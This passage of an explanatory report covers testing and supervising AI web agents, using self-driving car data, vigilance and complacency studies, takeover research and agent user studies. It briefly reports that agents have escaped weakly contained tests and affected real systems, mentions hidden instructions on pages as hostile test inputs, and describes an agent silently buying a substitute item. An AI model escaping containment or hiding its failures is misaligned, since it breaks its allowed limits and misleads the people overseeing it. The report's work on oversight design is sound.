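The rule of three assumes that the agent in use is the same as the one tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) warns that evidence may expire when the model, its instructions or its tools change. Waymo's comparison pools many versions of its software. This is reasonable for measuring the software's overall effect on road safety, but it is weaker evidence about the latest version. The problem is worse for web agents because the websites change too. A developer that released a new version every month would have to run 400 error-free bank transfers a day to complete one test of each version.

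Test tasks must also resemble the user's tasks. If 4% of flight bookings are multi-city trips, a test of 360 bookings includes about 14 of them. Even if the agent books all 14 correctly, it could still get one in five multi-city trips wrong in later use. Someone who mostly books such trips needs a test of multi-city bookings rather than the overall result.

Silent errors make an agent look more reliable in testing than it is. If the people checking the results notice only 40% of errors, 360 bookings with no noticed errors show that the error rate is below about 2.1%, not 0.83%. Showing that it is below 0.83% would take 900 such bookings.

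Complaint counts are also hard to interpret without a total, a problem IIHS found in the crash data. A company may know that 50 users reported wrong purchases but not how many purchases its agent made. Pan and colleagues recommend recording exposure, which for an agent could be measured in hours of work or tool calls, so that counts can be converted to rates. Those rates would still lack a human baseline like the public crash rate for drivers, because nobody keeps national statistics on how often people make mistakes such as booking the wrong flight.

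One flaw can also affect many users at once. Suppose an airline changes its date format one day in 200, and an agent then gets every booking wrong until its developer fixes the problem the next morning. The agent's long-run error rate is 0.5%, but a tester who makes 12,000 bookings on an ordinary day will see no errors. For this kind of flaw, those bookings are little more than one trial. A second agent that checks the first may not help much, since Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents running on the same model tend to fail together.

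Clustering matters in driving data too. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars in California left self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the exits from self-driving mode came in clusters, and after allowing for that the researchers could not distinguish the trend from zero.

### Testing in simulation and in parallel

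Testing web agents can be fast and harmless, which gives them a large advantage over cars. If a bank transfer takes ten minutes, one agent needs 2,000 hours to make 12,000 transfers, but a thousand copies can finish them in two hours at a simulated bank, without moving real money. The tester also knows the right answer to every task, so software can find silent errors by comparing each transfer's recipient and amount with the request.

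Tests can also include problems that users rarely encounter. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up testing: running more tasks, feeding the system bad or hostile inputs, and worsening the conditions it runs in. For a web agent, that could mean corrupted memory, tools that time out or pages with hidden instructions. The error rate in such a test is higher than in ordinary use, so testers have to scale it down according to how rarely these problems occur in real tasks, which they can learn only from real use.

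It is easier to show in simulation that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source Level 4 driving system in simulation and on a test track. It had only six of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A few thousand miles are enough to reject a system like that, but approving a good one takes millions of miles and a simulation realistic enough for the result to hold on the road.

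A copy of an airline's website may lack the pop-ups, sold-out fares or login problems that would confuse an agent on the real site. Testers can get closer to real use by running the agent on the live site and intercepting the final purchase, as ClawBench does. Pan and colleagues report that agents have escaped from weakly contained tests and affected real systems, so testers also have to isolate the agent properly.

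### Releasing an agent in stages

A company can collect the rest of the evidence from real use if it starts where errors are cheap. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years. A flight-booking agent could expand by type of fare:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Supervision | Clean bookings before the next stage |
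|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised trial | Prepare any booking | User approves every purchase | 30 |
| Limited scope | Buy refundable fares, where an error costs about $50 | Company checks every purchase afterwards | 360 |
| Wider scope | Buy non-refundable fares up to $600 | Company checks a sample | None |

The limited stage requires only 30 clean bookings because an error there costs just $50. With the same supervision costs as before, that puts the break-even rate at about 10%. The limited stage also produces the 360 bookings needed to justify the wider stage, at much lower risk than starting with non-refundable fares. A company with thousands of users could collect those bookings in a day, but it should spread them over several weeks and many airlines to catch intermittent flaws.

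An error that the user corrects during the supervised trial still counts as an error, because the user won't be there to correct it once supervision ends. Non-refundable fares have different pages and conditions, so the company should also test some of those bookings under supervision before the agent makes them alone.

The company also needs conditions for resuming supervision, and should set them before anyone has an interest in explaining an error away. Three errors in a batch of 100 bookings is one reasonable trigger, since an agent exactly at the flight's break-even error rate would make that many only about 5% of the time. The company should also resume supervision after a single severe error of a new kind or any failure of the checks themselves. If the model changes or the checkout page is redesigned, it should supervise the agent until the agent passes its tests again.

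Pan and colleagues recommend a response that matches the severity of the problem. The mildest is extra logging, followed by pausing the agent and asking for human confirmation, and the most severe is cutting the agent off completely. They also want a separate system, which the agent can't alter, to check every action before it takes effect. With such a system, a company could return all its users to the supervised stage within minutes, much less time than it takes to put safety monitors back in a fleet of cars.

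### Qualifying an agent together with its supervision

Testing an agent alone doesn't show how well it works with the person supervising it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the two together on a particular kind of work. Its method, READY, is a search for the cheapest form of supervision that reaches a chosen reliability target.

In its simplest form, the agent finishes each task and states its confidence. The system accepts results above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. If *c* is the share accepted without review, *a* is the success rate among those, and *h* is the success rate of the reviewed cases, overall reliability is

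*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

Suppose a user accepts without review the 80% of bookings in which a flight agent is most confident, and 99.5% of those are right. The user reviews the other 20%, and 98% of them end up right. Overall, 99.2% of bookings are right. The unreviewed bookings have an error rate of 0.5%, which is below the break-even rate for the flight, so the user can leave those unchecked and keep checking the rest.

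Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on another. The system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence range, not just the average, reaches the target. If it fails, nobody may adjust the threshold and retest it on the same cases. They count repeated runs of a case as one case and group cases from the same customer or website in the analysis. This partly prevents the mistake, described above, of treating related results as independent.

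A test of the method used 750 medical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, so a buyer comparing only success rates would have seen almost no difference between them. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

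The target was far below what a traveller or a bank customer would want. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on all 375 cases in the final test would only just meet the flight's break-even rate. Meeting the rate for a bank transfer would take 32 times as many cases.

Reviewing work only after it is finished suits web agents poorly, because a purchase may be irreversible by then. The agent could instead stop before paying and state its confidence. If a person can step in during the task, the intervention changes what the agent does next, so testers can't replay records of earlier runs and must test each form of supervision separately.

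READY explains what the company must redo when something changes. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the company can recalculate from existing records. If the definition of success changes, it can regrade those records, provided they contain enough detail. If the agent, its tools or its environment changes, the company has to run the tests again.

The least supported number in the medical example is *h*, the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed it was 90% without having people review the cases. This assumption also meant that no system could exceed 90% overall. If the agent had been right in half of the cases sent for review and the reviewer had corrected 40% of its errors, 70% of those cases would have ended up right, which is below the 76% target. A company can use READY to find the lowest *h* at which a system still qualifies, but it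 then has to find out whether its reviewers can reach that rate.

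## How well people pay attention to a system that rarely fails

The break-even calculation assumed that a user catches 40% of an agent's errors, no matter how often the agent makes them. In practice, people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so users may catch a smaller share of a more reliable agent's mistakes.

### Watching a clock for two hours

Psychologists began to study this problem during the Second World War, when British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay kept missing the blips that marked German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter that applies this research to tank crews, the operators were well trained and highly motivated but missed more blips the longer they watched. At the Royal Air Force's request, Norman Mackworth built a simple imitation of the task to find out why.

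Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, and participants had to report each skip.

Participants missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the two-hour session. The initial drop was about 10%, according to the chapter on tank crews. In later experiments, performance usually stopped declining within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

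A half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone message encouraging participants to try harder also sharply improved it, but warning them to expect more skips at a certain time made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, classifies the phone call as a useful interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

People also miss many signals before they get tired. In two of the three laboratories whose results the review plots, people caught only about 70% of signals at the start and just over half at the end.

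Watching an agent book one flight takes about six minutes, so most of this decline would not have time to set in, but it would for someone who supervises agents all afternoon. An agent's errors are also much rarer than Mackworth's skips. At the break-even rate for flights, with 50 steps per booking, about one step in 6,000 is wrong. People also detect fewer signals when routine events come faster, so an agent that clicks quickly may be harder to watch, although it finishes sooner.

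Researchers still disagree about why observers miss more signals the longer they watch. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from an ordinary event, become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or stop looking. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes often act together.

One theory is that people first overestimate how often signals occur, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Part of the decline would then be reasonable. A user who has seen 200 correct bookings has good reason to want stronger evidence before stopping the next one, because most suspicions will be false alarms. Missing errors because of daydreaming is not reasonable in this way, and breaks help with it more than further information about the agent does.

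### Rare targets in scans and luggage

Radiologists and airport screeners search for things that are almost never there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target. They also inspect fewer objects, according to eye-tracking research in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

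Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the scans over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers in that session, compared with 30% in the clinic, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study.

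Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found a much larger difference in millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

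If those catch rates applied to web agents, a more reliable agent could leave its users with more uncaught errors. An agent that gets 1% of bookings wrong makes 100 errors in 10,000 bookings, and users who catch 92% of those errors miss 8. An agent that gets 0.15% wrong makes 15 errors, but users who catch 27% of them miss about 11.

This is an extreme case. The rarest items in the game may also have been the hardest to recognise, and the radiologists' catch rate fell far less. If users' catch rate fell only that much, the more reliable agent would still leave fewer uncaught errors. But users have to look for many kinds of error, and each kind is rarer than errors overall. An agent with a 1% error rate might choose the wrong Portland in only one of 5,000 bookings.

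Feedback that each task succeeded may make users even less likely to respond to a rare failure. In a road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, rare hazards made people more reluctant to respond only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Agent users get this kind of feedback whenever a confirmation email shows that a booking went well.

### Bainbridge's ironies and complacency

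Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied the vigilance research to industrial control rooms. A company automates a process because a machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

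Bainbridge concluded that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to detect them. But then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A shopping agent hides a failure when it finds an item out of stock and buys a substitute without telling the user.

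In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people watch automation while doing something else. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with faults on the gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. For some participants, the system always caught the same share of faults. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the steady system caught far fewer of its failures than the people with the alternating one.

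*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a similar experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which the automation caught either 14 or 9. People whose system varied between those levels soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose system stayed at one level caught many fewer, although the researchers had told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable. Even when the automation failed completely for the last 20 minutes, they still caught fewer faults than the first group.

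People with a steady system did about equally well whether it left them two faults to catch per block or seven. This suggests that a steady record can make people complacent even when the record is poor. The level of reliability may still matter, because the groups were small and both systems were far less reliable than a good web agent. The evidence that high reliability itself makes it harder to pay attention comes mainly from the studies of rare targets.

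In the 1993 study, people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. Someone who only watches a web agent may also supervise well for a while, but saves no time by delegating. If they answer email in the meantime, they are in the same position as the participants who became complacent. Practice won't fix this, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which found complacency in experts as well as novices.

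### Drivers over weeks of use

Studies of partly automated cars follow people for weeks, while laboratory sessions last an hour or two. In 2020, IIHS and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on 20 drivers who borrowed cars for a month. By the end of the month, those with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengaging, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

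Warnings can change behaviour in ways designers don't want. In 2024, IIHS published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated beyond the first reminder fell by nearly two thirds. The drivers had learned to respond in time, usually by nudging the wheel, but they also spent more time looking away or doing other things around each warning.

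NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot showed what can happen when drivers stop paying attention. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough detail to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add more warnings and checks through a software update. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

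A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand but not where the driver is looking. Camera-based systems check the direction of the driver's face or eyes, warn a driver who looks away for too long, and may slow the car if the driver doesn't respond. When IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems in 2024, it wanted them to monitor both eyes and hands. It rated 11 of the systems poor and only one acceptable.

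The comparison between drivers and users of web agents fails in two ways. A driver knows that looking away for five seconds can be fatal, while an agent's user usually risks only money or embarrassment, so agent users probably look away more readily. Drivers also face the road and can legally do little else, while an agent's user is often at a computer and can easily switch to other work.

### What measures of attention miss

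Gaze tracking shows where someone is looking, but not whether they are taking anything in. A user can stare at a booking page while thinking about something else, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy numbers into a log without noticing what they were. A camera is therefore more reliable for detecting inattention than for confirming attention.

Researchers can also insert a probe, such as a light or a planted error, and see whether the person responds. This tests whether the person is paying attention as well as looking, but only at that moment. The probe can make people more alert, as Mackworth's telephone call did, and so make them seem more attentive than they usually are.

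A second task can measure attention more continuously. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which people watched a clock like Mackworth's and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over the session, they caught fewer of the clock's signals and responded to the light more slowly. Thirty-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. However, the second task also takes attention. In Mackworth's experiments, people who were also waiting for a telephone call did worse overall.

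The break-even formula depends on the share of errors that people catch, but measuring that share requires many known errors. An agent that gets one booking in 120 wrong makes only about ten errors in 1,200 bookings. Researchers can plant more errors, but then errors are no longer rare, and people will probably catch a larger share of them than they would in normal use. A user who stops every booking catches every error, so researchers also have to consider false alarms when they interpret the catch rate.

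### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how people supervise a web agent on pages with dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share their data. The researchers built 16 shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They supervised by watching recordings of Operator, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement.

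These are some of the shares of people who avoided the manipulation:

| Manipulation | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Extra item added to the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
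| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Misleading claims about other people's choices | 100.0% | 90.9% |

Average avoidance across all 16 designs rose from 72% to about 85%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped with 14 designs, but their figures show that avoidance improved for ten, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the difference between 100% and 90.9% may be one person.

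Some of the improvement came from the agent rather than from human attention. When the researchers ran Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people supervising the agent avoided the design 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone, but almost half of the supervised attempts still failed.

Many participants protected themselves by ending the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This counts as avoiding the manipulation even if the person never noticed it. In daily use, ending tasks this readily would also stop many that were going well.

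People saw less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Four participants said they looked only at the item the agent had picked, and two examined only the tab it had opened. One participant said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones."

Eight participants also described dividing their attention between the agent's plan and its actions, and often missing actions because the display changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Tang and colleagues suggest putting the agent's reasons on the web page itself and marking what it read and which options it considered.

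The conditions favoured the supervisors in one important respect, because every task contained a manipulation and participants never had to stay alert through a hundred harmless pages. Sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show what happens after a month of good results. Operator is also an old agent by now, and a newer one might avoid more of the manipulative designs by itself. That would reduce the harm but make the remaining failures rarer and harder to notice.

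### Developers who plan and review instead

Dhanorkar found that experienced software developers had mostly stopped watching agents as they worked. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning during a task. A few glanced at it, or became suspicious when a task took unusually long.

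The developers put their effort into the beginning and end of a task. Before the agent started, they wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They also split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. Dhanorkar suggests that the small tasks explain why they didn't watch the agents live, since an agent often finished before there was much to see. One developer also saw little point in stepping in, because a redirected agent didn't get back on track, and preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

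The developers checked the agent's finished work more closely when the stakes were higher, which fits the break-even formula. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

They also took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Some treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, or accepted code because it passed its tests. Others skimmed the changes, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language well enough to judge. A plan that specifies the right flight doesn't prove that the agent bought it. Studies of where people look when they review an agent's code, and how many errors they catch, test these habits more directly than interviews can.

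The study shows that skilled users can decide they don't need to watch an agent live, but it doesn't show that their methods catch enough errors. Developers can also test an agent's changes before applying them to a working product. Someone whose agent sends emails or buys tickets has fewer chances to check its actions before they take effect.

### Whether to monitor the user of an agent

A web agent could monitor its user much as a car does, by tracking their eyes with a webcam or prompting them to confirm they are still there. OpenAI's Operator had a simple version of this, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email if the user became inactive or moved to another page. This prevents the agent from working in someone's inbox while they are away, but a user may have the page open without reading it.

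In the flight example, stronger monitoring might be worthwhile if the agent errs on 1.5% of bookings and the share of errors the user catches has dropped from 40% to 10%. At that catch rate, the user loses about 10 cents per booking by watching and gains $1 by not watching. If monitoring restored the catch rate to 40%, watching would gain the user $2.59, which is $1.59 more than not watching. Monitoring would then be worth up to that difference per booking, or nearly five minutes of the user's time. At an error rate of 0.5%, not watching was already the best choice, so monitoring would only add to the user's burden.

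Tracking someone's gaze also may not restore the catch rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that showed searchers, as they worked, which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. This feedback didn't make them search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets.

Planting extra targets can help people find rare ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the original Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Airports use a similar method, projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. However, *Comparing Breast Screening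 Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each scan.

A company whose staff review hundreds of bookings a day could have its software occasionally show a wrong date, block the purchase, and tell the reviewer whether they had caught the planted error. The planted errors would have to cover the mistakes that matter, since practice at spotting wrong dates may not help with wrong passenger names. The company should also tell reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, because Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy the operator's trust in it. Planting errors makes no sense for a traveller who books ten flights a year, because they would see more drills than real mistakes.

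Most users would gain more from a short period of full attention than from constant reminders to watch. Just before payment, the agent could stop and show the route, date, fare and best alternatives on one screen, so the user can spend a minute checking only those. This addresses the narrow view that Tang and colleagues observed, and it uses the finding that people monitor well when they have no other task. Users may still stop reading the screen after approving it many times, which is a separate problem.

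One check isn't enough when an agent is clearing out an inbox, so having the agent pause whenever the user looks away may be worth the annoyance. Even then, the user would do better to watch it work in 15-minute sessions, with breaks, than to watch for two hours.

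## How people take back control

A user who notices an error still has to take control of the task in time to correct it. Driving researchers divide a takeover into stages, which also fit web agents:

| Stage | Driver | User of a web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears an alarm or sees a hazard | Reads a message or spots something odd |
| Understanding | Checks the road, mirrors and speed | Works out what the agent has done and left undone |
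| Deciding | Chooses to brake or change lanes | Chooses to continue, correct or cancel |
| Acting | Brakes or steers | Types, clicks or shuts the agent off |
| Stabilising | Drives steadily again | Leaves the task in order, or hands it back to the agent |

### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time in these studies runs from the alarm or hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 83 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

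Some of that range depends on what drivers are doing. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while looking at something with their hands free added 0.29. In the few studies that compared types of alarm, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster with sound or vibration than with a purely visual warning. They were also a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. People in an experiment also expect something to happen, so a driver who hasn't had to take over in months may be slower than these averages suggest.

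Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had more time available, so takeover times partly reflect how urgent people think the situation is. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested takeovers without time pressure. Twenty-six people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the automation until the car prompted them to take over. Taking over took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the engineering magazine Eureka. At the simulated speed of 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The readers were slower, and their times varied more.

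The slowest drivers might have reacted faster in an emergency, but a designer who allows only for the average driver will still leave many others too little time. For this reason, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton's announcement of the study, recommends looking at the whole range of takeover times.

Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. In the simulator study *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation* (Vogelpohl et al., 2018), 90% of heavily distracted drivers had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals within about seven seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to glance at the mirror and the speedometer. In the experiment described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, some drivers braked but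 could do nothing else to prevent a collision. A study that measures only takeover time would count them as having responded.

The same article cites research in which drivers almost never managed to stabilise the car in certain situations. The researchers recommended that the car then stop by itself, without asking the driver to take over. A web agent that lands on a suspicious payment page should likewise stop before asking the user.

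### What a car must do if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the main international rules for Level 3 motorway driving. When the system reaches a limit, it issues a "transition demand", an instruction to the driver to take over. It keeps driving while it waits, and the warning must become more insistent within four seconds. An earlier text of the regulation also requires any built-in screen the driver is using for something else, such as watching a film, to switch off as soon as the demand begins.

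If the driver doesn't respond to the demand to take over, the car begins a "minimal risk manoeuvre". It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally without braking hard. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this, unless it or the system has a severe fault. In the simulator studies, most drivers touched the controls within ten seconds, but some distracted drivers had not yet checked their mirrors.

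For a limit known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can still stop before the limit if the driver doesn't take over. This requires more than SAE's definition of Level 3, which doesn't require the system to bring the car to safety without the driver.

Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous. The first version of UN R157 covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, mostly in traffic jams, where the cars behind are also slow. Later amendments, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the limit to 130 and added rules for changing lanes and for the minimal risk manoeuvre. At the higher speed, a car may need to leave its lane to stop safely.

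### Why carmakers withdrew Level 3

Few drivers can buy a car that works this way. In February 2026, heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported that only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered Level 3 in Germany, and that both companies were dropping it. Mercedes also had the only Level 3 system in the United States, according to InsideEVs. In November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) confirmed that the updated 7 Series still lacked it. New-car buyers in both countries therefore appear to have no Level 3 option in late 2026, though older cars with it remain on the road.

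China is moving in the other direction, but so far mainly through trials. It approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). By mid-October 2026, a fleet of one of these models, the Arcfox Alpha S, had driven more than 150,000 kilometres on set routes such as an airport expressway. Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026) reports that Guangdong's economic planners want more carmakers to apply for approval and road trials.

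BMW's system cost about €6,000 and worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It didn't work in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C. The company's head of development told reporters that demand was too low for the system to be profitable, according to BMWBLOG. Mercedes's system could reach 95 kilometres an hour in Germany, but in the United States it worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles an hour.

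Mercedes told WardsAuto that getting approval state by state was complex, and that it was developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles an hour. By November its technology chief had described a plan to skip Level 3 for Level 4, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both companies now promote Level 2 systems, which work on many more roads but require the driver to keep watching.

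TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), an analyst's commentary, adds that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it. That may be right, but neither company has blamed takeovers for its decision, so the withdrawals are weak evidence that drivers can't handle takeovers. They are better evidence that people won't pay much to look away from the road for a few kilometres of slow driving. A shopping agent that users can leave unsupervised at only five retailers could disappoint people in the same way, although it needs no expensive sensors and can be worth having at a much lower price.

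### An agent stuck at a checkout

Suppose an agent is booking a Friday flight from Chicago to Portland. At 2:05 p.m. it submits the payment, and the bank asks for a code sent to the user's phone. The airline will hold the $284 fare for 20 minutes. The user is in a meeting and doesn't see the agent's message until 2:40, after the hold has expired.

During those 35 minutes, the hold has expired, the fare has changed to $310, and the airline has logged the user out, although nobody has been in danger. When the user opens the agent's browser, it shows a login page.

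A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but a user looking at a login page can't see which Portland the agent chose, whether it added insurance, or whether the payment went through. The user should check the payment first, because someone who wrongly assumes that it failed may buy a second ticket. To check, the user has to log in, look for a booking and perhaps look at the bank account. Only then can the user decide whether to pay $10 more than the original limit, look for another flight or give up.

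A better message from the agent would have shortened this work: "Chicago to Portland, Oregon, Friday 11 December, arriving 10:40 a.m., $284, no insurance. The payment has not gone through. Your bank has sent a code to your phone. The airline will hold the fare until 2:25 p.m. If you don't reply by then, I'll leave the booking unpaid."

When a web agent stops, its message to the user lists what is settled, what is still open, why it stopped, how long the user has to reply and what will happen if they don't. For a flight booking, the software should copy the price, city and payment status directly from the airline's page and the bank's response. If the model writes these details from memory, the message may repeat the error that the user needs to find.

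The last sentence of the message is the agent's version of a minimal risk manoeuvre. Leaving the booking unpaid is a safe default here, as long as the agent doesn't try another card or buy a more expensive fare while it waits. The agent in the earlier hotel example should ask before it cancels the old room, just as a Level 3 car has to ask the driver to take over before it reaches the motorway exit.

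Slow responses add to the cost of being on call. If the agent needs help with one booking in ten, and each takeover takes six minutes, the average cost is 20 cents per booking, compared with $2 for watching every one. But if a quarter of the requests go unanswered until the fare has risen by $60, the delays add $1.50 per booking, which cancels most of the saving. The agent could avoid many of these delays by searching while the user is busy and starting the payment when the user has agreed to be available.

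If the user enters the code and hands the task back, the agent has to read the page again before it continues. The user may also have changed the seat or flight, and an agent working from its earlier record could undo the change.

### Predicting when users will step in

An agent could also try to predict when its user would want to intervene, and ask only then. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected data for this from 20 people, who each did 20 tasks with a browser agent. Ten were standard, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each participant chose the other ten. Participants could pause the agent at any time, take over and hand control back.

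On average, people performed 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a standard task and 0.9 of the 7 steps in a task of their own. These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, but the paper reports 1,476, so it is unclear exactly how much of the work people did.

Users stepped in to correct wrong clicks, to free an agent that was repeating itself, and to deal with menus and captchas it couldn't handle. Some stopped it before a step they feared they couldn't undo. Others realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent going wrong. For example, a user asks for toothpaste and names a brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one. If that user weren't watching, they would get the wrong toothpaste even though the agent had followed the instruction.

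Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups:

| Pattern | How often the person steps in | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent usually finishes alone |
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The person tends to finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person returns control to the agent |

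The labels are useful for design. Someone who tends to finish the task alone needs a working page and a record of what remains, while someone who hands control back needs an agent that detects the changes. But the number of groups means little, because the researchers set the sorting method to produce four, and 20 people is a small sample to divide into four groups.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off users, who never intervened. The paper reports improvements of 61.4 to 63.4% over the untrained versions of the models. These are percentage-point gains on a measure that gives credit for correctly predicting no intervention. The best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, but a model that always predicted no intervention would have scored the same, because users intervened at only 14.7% of the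 steps.

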